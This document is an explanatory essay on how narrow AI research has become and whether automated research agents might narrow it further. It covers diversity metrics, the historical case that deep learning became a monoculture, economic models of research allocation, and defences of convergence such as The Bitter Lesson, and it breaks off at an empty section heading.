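# How narrow human AI research has become, and whether automating it would narrow it further

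## How the variety of a research field is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the study of how to build computer systems that can do things such as recognise images, use language and plan. Researchers have tried very different designs. In the 1950s they wrote logical rules into computers, and in the 1980s they built expert systems, which stored the knowledge of human specialists. Since the 2010s one approach, deep learning, has pulled ahead of the others, and *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) describes a worry that the field may settle on it too early. AI systems have now begun to do research themselves. If they come to do most of it, the variety of the field will depend on how alike their work is. Judging that requires a human baseline, which is how alike the work of human researchers already is.

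Deep learning means training neural networks of many layers on large amounts of data. Training adjusts the links between a network's simple artificial neurons to reduce prediction errors. A large language model (LLM) is a deep learning model trained to predict text; most leading AI systems are now built on one. Researchers rank methods using benchmarks, each with a fixed task, a fixed dataset and a score. An AI research agent is a system built on an LLM that proposes research ideas, runs experiments or writes papers with little human help. Most of the agents that Tang and Yang (2026) tested in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* start from a handful of papers, search for more and draft an idea. Some then criticise and revise it, while others stage a debate among several simulated researchers or a tournament between competing hypotheses.

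### Variety, balance and disparity

Thematic diversity means how varied the topics and methods of a body of research are. Variety is the number of topics, balance is how evenly researchers spread their work over them, and disparity is how different the topics are from one another. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, drew this division from ecology, economics, energy policy and many other fields, and argued that diversity requires all three. Counting types is not enough, because twenty varieties of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Measuring only how different the types are is not enough either, because an electricity supply that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources is arguably less diverse than one that draws equally on three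 more similar sources.

People can agree on all the counts and still disagree about which of two communities is more diverse. *Entropy and diversity* (Leinster, 2020) compares two groups of birds. The first has four species, but most of the birds belong to one of them. The second has three species in equal numbers. Someone who values every species will call the first group more diverse, while someone who values balance will choose the second. Leinster holds that neither is wrong. Much of the dispute over AI research is similar. A field in which most people work on LLMs while small groups still work on every old method resembles the first group, and whether it counts as narrow depends partly on which of the two views one takes.

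### The formulas

Write pᵢ for the share of papers on topic i. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares:

H = Σ pᵢ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is calculated by squaring each topic's share of a field's papers and adding the squares. It equals the chance that two papers picked at random are on the same topic. The index is 1/n for n equal topics and 1 for a single topic, so a higher figure means less diversity. American competition regulators apply the same index to market shares. Because the shares are squared, large topics dominate the result and small ones have little effect.

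Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory, gives small topics more weight:

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy, S, measures how uncertain one is about the topic of a paper picked at random. Its units are hard to picture, so it is easier to read its exponential, eˢ, which is called the effective number of topics. As van Dam explains in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019), this is the number of equally large topics that would be just as diverse. If two fields have the same pattern of shares and no topics in common, pooling them doubles the effective number but not the entropy. Leinster gives the example of the great apes, which have eight species but an effective number of about one, because 99.99% of all individuals are human.

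The effective number belongs to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers, in which a parameter q sets how much rare types count. At q = 0 the Hill number is the count of topics, at q = 1 it is eˢ, at q = 2 it is 1/H, and as q grows without limit it approaches 1 divided by the largest share. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) criticizes all Hill numbers for treating every pair of types as completely different. Twenty small variations on image classification would score as highly as twenty unrelated lines of research.

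Rao-Stirling diversity repairs this by bringing in a distance dᵢⱼ between each pair of topics:

D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ (each pair counted once)

D is half the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random. Stirling proposed the formula as a general tool, and the name "Rao-Stirling" also credits Rao for an earlier version from 1982, which *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals* (2018) cites. Klinger and colleagues treat two topics as close if they often occur in the same papers, but distance could also be based on shared authors. *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) raises the fair objection that the formula has only two factors for three concepts. The topic shares combine variety and balance, so a change in D doesn't show which of the two changed.

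The economist Martin Weitzman left the shares out. Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, built a measure from distances alone, and in *What to Preserve?* (1993) he applied it to the fifteen species of crane. The definition is recursive:

V(set) = the largest value, over all members i, of V(set without i) + distance from i to its nearest relative in the set

Take three topics, two of them 1 unit apart and the third 10 units from both. Their diversity, V, is 11, plus a constant for having any topic at all. Losing the distant topic lowers V by 10, while losing one of the two close topics lowers it by 1. On a family tree, V is the total length of the branches. The whooping crane is rare, but preserving it adds less to V than one might expect because it has several close relatives. V does not depend on population size, so a topic with one paper counts as much as a topic with ten thousand. Klinger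 and colleagues apply this measure to AI papers alongside Rao-Stirling and two measures of balance. They interpret it as an indicator of what a field still has room for, rather than what most people in it do.

Researchers can also compare texts directly, without sorting them into topics. They turn each paper or idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and average the distance between all pairs. They usually use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings and equals 0 when they point the same way. The Jensen-Shannon distance instead compares each paper's word frequencies with the average of the two papers, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for papers with no words in common. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, define topic diversity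 as the mean Jensen-Shannon distance between papers. Since 100,000 papers make about 5 billion pairs, they drew random samples of pairs for each year. Two random papers have few words in common, so the values are close to 1 and any trend shows up as a small change.

Mean pairwise distance is in effect the Rao-Stirling formula with every paper treated as its own topic, up to a factor of about two. It needs no topic labels, but it can rise even as a field narrows. If papers are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, their mean distance is 1/3. If they then split evenly into two tight clusters at the ends, it rises to 1/2, although the field now contains only two ideas.

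### Narrowing in relative and in absolute terms

Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year on four topics, with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Some years later it publishes 10,000 a year, and the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. For simplicity, this example sets the distance between any two topics to 1 and leaves out Weitzman's constant.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per topic | 400, 300, 200, 100 | 7,000, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 |
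| Herfindahl index | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Effective number of topics | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Rao-Stirling diversity | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Weitzman diversity | 3 | 3 |

The Herfindahl index rises from 0.30 to 0.52, and the effective number of topics, calculated from Shannon entropy, falls from 3.6 to 2.6. No topic has shrunk, however. The smallest has ten times as many papers as before, and even the topic whose share fell from 30% to 10% has more than tripled. Weitzman diversity is unchanged because the same four topics exist at the same distances from each other. The field has narrowed in relative terms but not in absolute terms, so someone who says it has narrowed and someone who says it has not can both be right.

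AI research has grown so fast that a topic can lose share while its paper count rises. ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted 198 papers in 2017 and roughly nineteen times as many in 2025, according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). A topic that fell from 10% of that conference to 1% would still have grown from about 20 papers to nearly 40. In *Paper Espresso*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed the same pattern in several of the largest topics, including LLMs, among recent papers that had drawn attention online.

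Whether the number of people working on an approach or their share of the field matters more depends on the worry. An approach probably needs some minimum number of people to survive, so the absolute count matters if the worry is that it will die out. The share seems more informative about competition for jobs, computing power and reviewers' attention, which go to one approach at the expense of another.

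### Topics, methods, datasets and institutions

A field can also narrow in its methods, its datasets, or the set of institutions that decide its direction, and any of these can happen without the others. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) treats them as separate dimensions of a corpus of more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences.

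Changes in methods are the easiest to miss. The transformer, a neural network design, spread through both computer vision and language processing, as Zhou, Pan and Ke note in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026). The two topics came to share a technique, but the number of topics stayed the same. Methods can also change within a single topic. Du and colleagues tracked reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In mid-2024, about a quarter of the papers on it mentioned learning from human feedback; by early 2025, about 65% mentioned a newer algorithm, GRPO. A measure of topics would have shown only that reinforcement learning was growing.

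Diversity measures built on pairs cannot distinguish an element shared by all categories from different elements shared by each pair. Van Dam shows this with a toy case in which three industries each employ three occupations. In the first version, all three industries have one occupation in common. In the second, each pair of industries shares a different occupation. Every pairwise similarity is 1/5 and Rao-Stirling diversity is 4/15 in both versions, although the first has seven occupations in total and the second has six. Van Dam ranks the first as more diverse because it has more occupations. But if the industries are research topics and the occupations are methods, the first is also more exposed to lock-in, the state in which a field cannot easily leave a dominant design even if a better one exists. A flaw in the common method would affect every topic at once.

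The variety of datasets can also shrink unnoticed, if papers on many topics all report results on the same few benchmarks. Research can be concentrated in a few institutions or countries and still be varied. In the corpus of Zhou and colleagues, six countries account for 60% of the papers, but their strengths differ. China's are largely in computer vision, Japan's are in robotics, and the United States has a broad set that includes language processing. Research can also be narrow when many institutions do it, if thousands of university groups work on an agenda that a few laboratories set.

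### How data choices create or hide a trend

The result of any measure above can depend on which papers are used. Klinger and colleagues used arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. Zhou and colleagues used 494,311 papers published between 1990 and 2021 in 41 conferences and 139 journals. In this second corpus, journals publish relatively more on fuzzy logic and expert systems, and conferences more on robotics and deep learning, so a study of conferences alone would find more deep learning. The two corpora also show opposite trends after 2012. In the journals and conferences, the Gini coefficient of topic shares (a standard measure of inequality) fell until about 2012 and then rose. On arXiv, balance among topics improved after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. The two teams used different topic models, which may explain some of the difference, but changes in who posts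 on arXiv could also contribute. Of the AI papers there, 94% date from after 2012, and when a new community starts posting, the corpus gains topics that the field already had.

Topic labels can change the result as much. Suppose that in the later period of the four-topic example, papers on the dominant topic are split evenly between two names for it. The shares become 0.35, 0.35, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the effective number of topics rises from 3.6 in the earlier period to 4.2, so a marked narrowing appears as a broadening. Rao-Stirling diversity stays at 0.24 if the distance between the two names is zero, which is the best practical argument for including distances.

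Du and colleagues used an LLM to give each paper free-form labels, so "VLMs" and "Vision-Language Models" counted as separate topics. Entropy over the monthly labels stayed near 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally common topics. They conclude that the frontier is broadening, which is hard to accept on this evidence. After they merged the variants, the shares of the five largest topics added up to 56% (somewhat more than their true coverage, since a paper can carry several labels). The monthly intake also grew from 259 papers to a peak of 923, and a larger sample turns up more rare labels, which raises measured entropy, so variety could have fallen while measured entropy stayed flat. The corpus also includes only the 2–3% of arXiv papers that users of one website singled out.

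Most studies avoid free labels by using a topic model, a statistical method that sorts the words of many papers into topics and gives each paper a mix of them. Researchers still have to make choices, such as how many topics to use and which to discard. Zhou and colleagues tried between 50 and 500 topics and settled on 150, with similar results at 100 and 200. Klinger and colleagues' model produced 750, of which they discarded 193 as too generic or too hard to interpret. Effective numbers from the two studies are therefore not comparable. A model fitted mostly to recent papers may also draw fine distinctions among recent themes and lump older ones together. Klinger and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis with 1,000 papers from each year.

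Measures that compare texts directly can mistake a change in wording for a change in topic. Bekkerman and colleagues found that measured topic diversity in the health and life sciences fell faster after 2022, as LLMs came into use. But most of the decline disappeared when they removed 105 stock phrases, because biomedical papers had begun to carry the same standard passages on licensing, data access and authors' roles. Embeddings are open to the same error and are harder to inspect, because closeness between papers may reflect subject, method or house style. If thousands of authors polish their prose with the same LLM, their papers may become more similar even if their research topics stay the same.

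### Building a human baseline

A comparison of agents with people has all these problems too, so the two samples must match in as many respects as possible. Tang and Yang compare AI-generated ideas with human papers from the same research area, using one human paper for every AI idea and the same embedding for both. Matching by area is essential because papers from one specialism look more alike than papers from the whole of computer science. Matching by number matters more for counts of topics, which keep rising as papers are added, than for mean pairwise distance, which does not change systematically with sample size.

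Agents' new ideas are hard to compare with the abstracts of finished papers, because part of the distance between two abstracts may come from results that no proposal contains. Tang and Yang also assign the research areas to the agents, so their baseline can show whether agents propose similar ideas within an area, but not whether they would all pick the same few areas if they could choose. That second kind of narrowing may be more important for the field as a whole.

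The date of the baseline also matters. Human papers from before LLMs came into wide use show what people did without them, but many come from a time when the field had different topics and far fewer researchers. Recent papers represent the present field better, but they already show some machine influence. Bekkerman and colleagues found 796 common words whose use surged after 2022, though the vocabulary as a whole hardly changed. Agents that match a human baseline could still leave the field too narrow, because human researchers may already have crowded too closely around one approach.

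## The case that AI research narrowed too early

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, make a detailed historical case that this crowding has already happened. They call AI research a monoculture, a field in which one approach has displaced most of the alternatives. That approach is scaling, which means building ever larger deep learning models and training them on ever more data. They don't deny that scaling has worked, but they argue that large networks are harder to explain, and need more data and electricity, than methods researchers were exploring in the 2000s, and that the field has few incentives left to look for anything else. Their evidence comes from archives, a count of papers, and 45 interviews with researchers, government officials, executives and others.

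### Rival schools and the first benchmarks

In this history, the early field was varied and unproductive. After a founding workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at Carnegie Mellon tried to imitate how people think. John McCarthy, who moved from MIT to Stanford, wanted machines to reason by formal logic, while Marvin Minsky at MIT expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together. Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell built perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. These groups did not agree on what would count as progress, and their computers were too weak to test a theory on more than toy problems. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded the leading laboratories for decades with few conditions, starting with a $2.2 million grant to MIT in 1963. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons could not solve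 a class of simple problems, and interest in neural networks collapsed. The market for expert systems also collapsed in the late 1980s, and the field lost much of its funding.

DARPA responded by changing how it awarded grants. In 1985 Allen Sears, who managed its small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. Each team would run its program on unseen recordings, the most accurate transcription would win the grant, and all teams would have to share their methods. The first contest, in 1987, set a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon against a statistical system from the company BBN, which used a hidden Markov model. Linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's system won narrowly, then decisively the next year, with five more teams invited. Koch and Peterson treat this as a real discovery, because the contests had used a crude score to settle a question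 that years of argument had not. Similar contests spread to information retrieval and computer vision. Eventually a record score on some benchmark became necessary, though not sufficient, for a paper to get into the main machine learning conferences.

The field stayed varied for about 25 years despite all this. Decision trees, which classify things through a series of simple questions, were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s, as were Bayesian networks, maps of how probabilities depend on one another. Support vector machines, which separate categories by the widest possible margin, took over in the mid-1990s, and a newer family of Bayesian models rivalled them in the 2000s. Neural networks competed throughout. Koch and Peterson attribute this variety partly to scarce data and slow computers, which kept any one family of methods from becoming much more accurate than the rest. Researchers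 also still cared about more than accuracy. They often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favoured methods that could learn from little data, and in their main theories they weighed accuracy against computing cost or simplicity.

### The break of 2013

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into categories, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its nearest rival's. Its design was close to that of LeNet, a network from 1989. The main difference was that LeNet had about 10,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while AlexNet had 60 million. AlexNet's makers could train it because they used graphics processing units (GPUs), chips developed for video games and film effects.

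Koch and Peterson measured what came next using 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues. They searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords tied to five approaches, then used a statistical model to estimate the rate of publication for each and when that rate changed significantly. The rate for deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed flat. Koch and Peterson write that those methods "effectively faded away", and add in a footnote that steady output in an exponentially growing field means declining relevance.

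So this is narrowing only in relative terms, and it doesn't show that deep learning grew at the expense of its rivals. That depends on how many of the people who entered the field after 2012 would have worked on something else, or not entered at all, without deep learning. Grouping papers by keywords for "deep learning" also hides any variety within the approach. Klinger and colleagues, who measured topics across a wider set of papers, found that diversity stagnated but did not collapse.

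In 2024 Koch and Peterson argued that benchmarks created the conditions for deep learning to take over. The newer version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, argues that the two reinforced each other. Benchmarks measured accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and because nobody could see how these networks reached their answers, reviewers relied more on benchmarks to judge them. This explanation fits the dates better. Benchmarks had been in place since 1987 without producing a monoculture, so they cannot have been enough by themselves. A monoculture also required a method whose accuracy kept rising with more data and computing power.

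### Why researchers join the majority

Koch argues on his University of Chicago research page, *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*, that evaluation shapes later research, because the work that researchers choose to publish and promote affects where the science goes. A researcher who needs a record score to publish can start from the leading method, whose code is usually public, change one component and gain a fraction of a point. If she starts on a new method instead, it will probably score worse for years. Koch and Peterson say the safest career choice is to make small changes to whatever method currently leads. Companies face a similar choice. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that the gains from adding data and computation may shrink, "but at least you are guaranteed", while an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable.

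A new method starts further behind an established one than the difference between their ideas would explain. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, point out that an established method has years of tuned settings, training recipes and software behind it, much of which a challenger has to rebuild before anyone can compare the two fairly. Their main example is machine translation, where researchers had tried neural networks by 1997 but statistical systems dominated until about 2014. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks eventually vindicated neural translation, and argue only that they delayed it. But benchmarks may not have caused much of the delay. If the neural systems of 1997 lacked the data and computers they needed, more generous reviewers would not have made them succeed much sooner.

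Which method ranks first also depends on the test. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) describe two imaginary models, one more accurate when examples are few and the other when they are plentiful, so the size of the dataset determines which ranks first. ImageNet was very large, and Dotan and Milli argue that AlexNet's victory led researchers both to adopt deep learning and to make more of their comparisons where data and computing power were abundant, the conditions that suit deep learning best. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) adds that once a class of models becomes fashionable, more people adapt and tune it, which also improves its scores. A gap on a leaderboard therefore probably overstates how much better the popular method is, but it is hard to tell by how much because nobody has put the same effort into the unpopular one.

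Hardware can similarly favor one idea over another. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which GPUs do quickly because they carry out many calculations at once. Computer Architecture Today, a blog on chip and computer design, contrasts two projects from 2012, DistBelief, which used tens of thousands of ordinary processor cores, and AlexNet, which used two GPUs. Hooker is as concerned about the future as the past, because the more closely manufacturers fit their chips to current methods, the more expensive it becomes to try an idea that needs a different kind of calculation.

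*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the hardware lottery argument to LLMs. Most LLMs use the transformer, and chip designers now optimise for it. Text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several steps, might be better in the long run but lacks hardware that runs it efficiently. The paper accepts that hardware lotteries can also speed up progress by concentrating effort on what works on existing machines.

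Neural networks benefited by luck from GPUs, whose development gamers had paid for, but it is less clear that luck explains why other methods fell behind. Koch and Peterson report that the rival methods could not exploit GPUs or large datasets to the same extent, which may be a lasting weakness. The ability to turn cheap computation into accuracy is a real advantage, and much of the dispute over whether the field converged too soon depends on whether that advantage counts as merit or luck.

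Tools and skills reinforce deep learning's lead. As it grew more popular, Google and Facebook developed TensorFlow and PyTorch, software packages that made neural networks much easier to build. Dotan and Milli observe that such packages can also benefit other kinds of model, but much less. Chip makers designed products for deep learning, and researchers collected larger datasets. Each of these investments makes deep learning more attractive to others, who then have a reason to add their own.

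Economists call this pattern increasing returns. It can end in lock-in, where an accidental early lead can matter more than quality. Klinger and colleagues cite the QWERTY keyboard and the nuclear reactor as examples. Early military demand led the nuclear industry to adopt a light-water design that was less suitable for civilian use.

AI research has so far been less stuck than those industries. It moved from rules to statistics within a few years of the 1987 contest, and from support vector machines to deep learning almost as soon as AlexNet won. In both cases a benchmark result helped persuade people to leave the dominant method, which is evidence against any strong claim that benchmarks keep a field from changing methods. But the speech researchers of 1987 had much less invested in their tools than AI companies have now, so past switches may not show how easy the next one would be.

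### Diversity as a public good

The economic argument is that the incentives above can lead researchers to make choices that are good for them but bad for the field, because diversity in research is a public good. Everyone benefits if somebody keeps working on an alternative approach, including people who did nothing to support it, so each researcher has a reason to leave that work to others.

A made-up example shows how large the gap can be. A researcher can choose between the dominant method and a neglected one. If she works on the dominant method, she can expect credit worth 3, but a competitor would otherwise have earned 2 of that with much the same result, so the field gains only 1. The neglected method has a one in ten chance of being needed some day. If it is needed, her work on it will be worth 100 to the field, but she will get credit for only 20 because later researchers will improve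 on it. On average, then, working on the neglected method is worth 10 to the field and 2 to her. She chooses the dominant method because she expects more credit for it, and the field gains 1 instead of 10. If she could expect credit for 40 of the 100, the neglected method would be worth an average of 4 to her, and she would choose it instead.

Three economic models explain different parts of this gap. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) explains why working on an alternative brings so little reward, and *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* (Kortum, 2012) illustrates the logic with electric cars. In Acemoglu's model, each product has a technology in current use and an alternative that will replace it at some unknown date. Whoever improves the alternative today earns nothing until it comes into use, and by then someone else will probably have made a better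 version. Society gains more from the early improvement than its inventor does, because later inventors build on it, so too little research goes into alternatives.

Kortum also built a simpler version of the model, in which one can calculate the share of research that goes to the alternative:

share = ((ζ − 1)h − r) / (ζa)

Here h is the chance per year that the alternative takes over, a is the number of innovations per year, r is the rate at which people discount the future, and ζ is how much easier advances are on the less explored technology. Suppose the alternative has a 10% chance of taking over each year, advances on it are twice as easy, the discount rate is 5% and there is one innovation a year. Then 2.5% of research goes to the alternative, whereas a planner who cared about total benefit would put all research into it.

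Kortum notes that this last result makes the model harder to use as an argument for diversity, since in his version research is diverse under the market but not under the planner. Acemoglu's model still supports the narrower claim that researchers do too little work on alternatives.

Kortum also doubts the mechanism. In both versions, an alternative becomes less attractive as more people work on it, because each person's advance becomes obsolete sooner. He suspects that more people make it more attractive, at least up to a point. Battery researchers learn from one another, so the electric car needed a critical mass of them, which it lacked. If he is right, a field that spread its dissenters thinly over twenty neglected methods would gain little. Koch and Peterson's flat lines would then be mildly reassuring, since they suggest that researchers kept publishing about as many papers on each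 rival approach as before.

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) explains why people crowd into the popular area. It assumes that the supply of researchers is fixed and that everyone knows the value of each open problem, and finds that competing researchers put too much effort into the most valuable problems. Hopenhayn's seminar abstract *The Direction of Innovation* (Tinbergen Institute, 2017) gives three reasons. The first two are that each new entrant takes returns away from competitors and duplicates some of their costs. The third, which is new to this literature, is that a good problem left unsolved keeps its value for later, but no competitor has a reason to wait because somebody else would solve it first. People therefore solve good problems too soon, and the ones left are worse on the whole than they would be under the best allocation of researchers.

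An earlier version, Squintani and Hopenhayn (2016), makes the stronger point that this happens even when inventors earn the full social value of their inventions. If the model applies to AI, deep learning could be the most valuable area and still have too many people working in it.

Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, assume that firms choose which inventions to pursue and can't always capture the value of what they invent. In their model, firms race towards easy projects of lower value, but also take on difficult ones when they can keep more of the benefit. Klinger and colleagues use this model to argue that companies will favour quick returns over research with larger long-term benefits, though the model also allows for firms being too radical.

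Bryan and Lemus's argument about policy seems more useful here. A policy that corrects the direction of research has to depend on the properties of inventions that firms could have made but did not. Patents and prizes reward only what somebody has invented, and according to another version of the abstract, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), they may leave society worse off than no policy. A benchmark works much like a prize in this respect, because it can rank only the methods that people submit, not those that nobody has tried.

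These models show how a field of sensible people could end up too narrow, but none of them is about AI or was estimated on AI research. Whether AI research has become too narrow depends on quantities like the 20 and the 100 in the example, and nobody knows their values for AI.

### What a narrow field could lose

Klinger and colleagues name three benefits of technological diversity, the first of which is resilience. If a dominant design turns out to have a serious defect, a society with alternatives can switch. Dependence on the combustion engine, for example, became a problem once people understood its effect on the climate. In 2022, Klinger and colleagues worried that deep learning systems failed outside the conditions they were trained in, used a lot of energy, and relied on datasets too large to check for private or discriminatory content. Resilience requires usable alternatives, but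 they need not be popular, so a few well-equipped groups might be enough to sustain them.

Inclusion requires different designs for different users. Education has less data than advertising, and doctors may need a system whose reasoning they can inspect. Pretrained models have weakened the point about data, because a school can adapt a general model with far less data than it would need to train one from scratch. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives a more current example. Most popular LLM benchmarks test only English, so researchers who build systems for less widely used languages get little recognition.

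The last of the three is creativity, by which Klinger and colleagues mean recombining ideas from different traditions. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with tree search, a much older technique. Lotfi and colleagues trace a longer chain that starts with work on machine translation, which produced the attention mechanism. Attention lets a network weigh the relevance of each word to the others. It became the core of the transformer, and DeepMind adapted transformer designs in AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes and led to a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Researchers designed another network, U-Net, in 2015 to outline structures in medical images, and by 2020 others were using it as the main network in diffusion models, which generate pictures.

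These examples are persuasive evidence that recombination is valuable, but they all date from after 2012, when the monoculture had supposedly set in. They also make it hard to accept Koch and Peterson's statement that there were essentially no major innovations in network design between 2017 and 2021, unless one counts diffusion as a new training method rather than a new design. Lotfi and colleagues answer that the field was using up a stock of ideas built by a more varied generation. That may be true, but we will see it only if the stock runs out.

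Backpropagation is the standard example of what a field can lose by neglect. It calculates how much each link in a neural network contributed to an error, so that training can correct it. Related ideas appeared in control theory by 1960. Seppo Linnainmaa described the mathematical core in his 1970 master's thesis, which was written in Finnish about numerical error and did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos applied such techniques to neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis while trying to model political forecasting. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method popular in 1986, but in the late 1990s most researchers turned to support vector machines, which scored better at the time. Networks trained by backpropagation became the basis of the field only after 2012. In a 2017 interview that Klinger and colleagues quote, the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum hoped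 for a similar revival of his own line of work, though he thought it might take another couple of decades.

Lotfi and colleagues conclude that nobody could have designed a benchmark for backpropagation in advance, because nobody in AI knew the field needed it. That seems right for the years before 1986. The later neglect of neural networks is harder to call a mistake, because they were slow and difficult to train on the computers of the 1990s, and it was reasonable to prefer support vector machines.

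The timing also weakens the larger argument. Backpropagation was neglected during the period of rival schools and the later period of competing model families, which Koch and Peterson describe as the more varied eras. A small group of enthusiasts kept working on it, and a benchmark brought it back. This history supports protecting a few people who work on unfashionable ideas, but it is little evidence of whether a monoculture neglects more good ideas than a varied field does.

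### The argument in 2026

Recent critics have focused on benchmarks. Lotfi and colleagues, who include Peter Norvig, co-author of a leading AI textbook, borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it refers to a trait that evolved for one function later serving another. For example, small bones in the jaws of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also find new uses if they last long enough, and they argue that a field that judges everything by benchmarks imposes an "exaptation tax" by making it harder for ideas with no immediate use to survive.

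They accept that benchmarks served the field well while its question was whether machines could behave intelligently. Success is well defined for tasks such as recognizing a bird in a photograph or playing Go. They worry about using benchmarks to judge whether AI systems are aligned with human values, interpretable and safe, because people disagree about what those words mean, and even mathematical definitions of fairness can contradict one another. Researchers who settle early on a score for safety may improve the score without making systems safer. This version of the argument is stronger because it concedes most of what a defender of deep learning would say about its achievements so far.

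Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, complains that reviewers treat large models and elaborate experiments as a sign of depth, a "complexity premium" that shuts out people who could test a good idea on a small budget. He wants reviewers to ask what behaviour an idea predicts and whether that behaviour appears in a modest experiment. He is nearly as critical of theorists for proving results about networks so simplified that the proofs may not apply to real ones. Koch and Peterson credit formal theory with helping to keep the field varied before 2012. If Diaz-Rodriguez is right, more theory of the present kind would do little to restore that variety.

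Branford and Kraft also make a moral criticism, based on the philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of oppression. They argue that researchers often have no professional choice but to work on raising a narrow set of public scores, while wealthy laboratories turn the resulting improvements into products and prestige. This limits the range of research in the way Koch and Peterson describe, because people concentrate on work that can improve those scores.

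*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) finds that the benchmarks companies highlight work less as standard measurements than as flexible marketing material. Many are framed as measures of general knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and mathematics. This criticism is serious, but it is hard to reconcile with Koch and Peterson's older one, whose mechanism needs a fixed score that everybody must beat. If companies can pick whichever benchmark makes them look best, the pressure to converge on one method has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from cost or from customers.

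Defenders of benchmarks accept many of these criticisms. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls the case against benchmarks clear, but their success in driving progress undeniable.

The hardest objection is that nobody can observe an idea the field never developed, so the claim that it narrowed too early may be impossible to refute. Lotfi and colleagues concede that we can't know what the field would otherwise have developed. They reply that conservationists can't say which lost species would have proved essential either, yet have good reason to protect biodiversity. The comparison helps, but a neglected method, unlike an extinct species, can be recovered from the published literature, and researchers discovered the idea behind backpropagation more than once. The field does lose people who know how to make a method perform, along with the software and trained students.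 The time it takes to rebuild these is probably the better measure of what a narrow field puts at risk.

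## The case that AI research converged on what works

It may be sensible for a field to neglect a method when another works far better, if the field can rebuild the neglected one in a few years. People who defend the convergence on deep learning see the variety of earlier decades mostly as a sign that nothing worked very well, and they think researchers moved to deep learning because it finally worked well.

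### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods able to use more computation eventually work best, by a large margin. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, but the amount a researcher has hardly changes during one project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people already know about the task. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge makes the program too complicated to take full advantage of faster machines.

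Sutton's first example is chess, where the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search with special hardware, to the dismay of most computer chess researchers, who had been trying to encode human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, search combined with learning from self-play made earlier efforts to encode knowledge of Go irrelevant. Statistical models also won a contest in speech recognition, which Sutton dates to the 1970s and Koch and Peterson date to 1987. Early vision researchers looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but modern networks do much better with far less built in.

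If Sutton is right, deep learning's fit with cheap hardware was more merit than luck. But he recommends search and learning in general, and doesn't argue that everyone should use the same kind of network. He also expects breakthroughs to come from "an opposing approach" that scales better than the favoured one, which is awkward for anyone content with the present consensus. A funder acting on his lesson in 1990 would have had to support methods that were doing worse than their rivals at the time.

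The older field may also have been less varied than its list of methods suggests. In an interview for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), Zachary Lipton recalls that earlier methods depended on features, measurements that people designed by hand to summarise an image or a text. Practitioners used to say that one great feature was worth far more than any difference between algorithms. If they were right, the rival families of methods in the 2000s were partly interchangeable, and the field lost less than it seems when one of them took over. But it did lose much of the work on features, which had drawn on different knowledge in each area.

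### A maturing science

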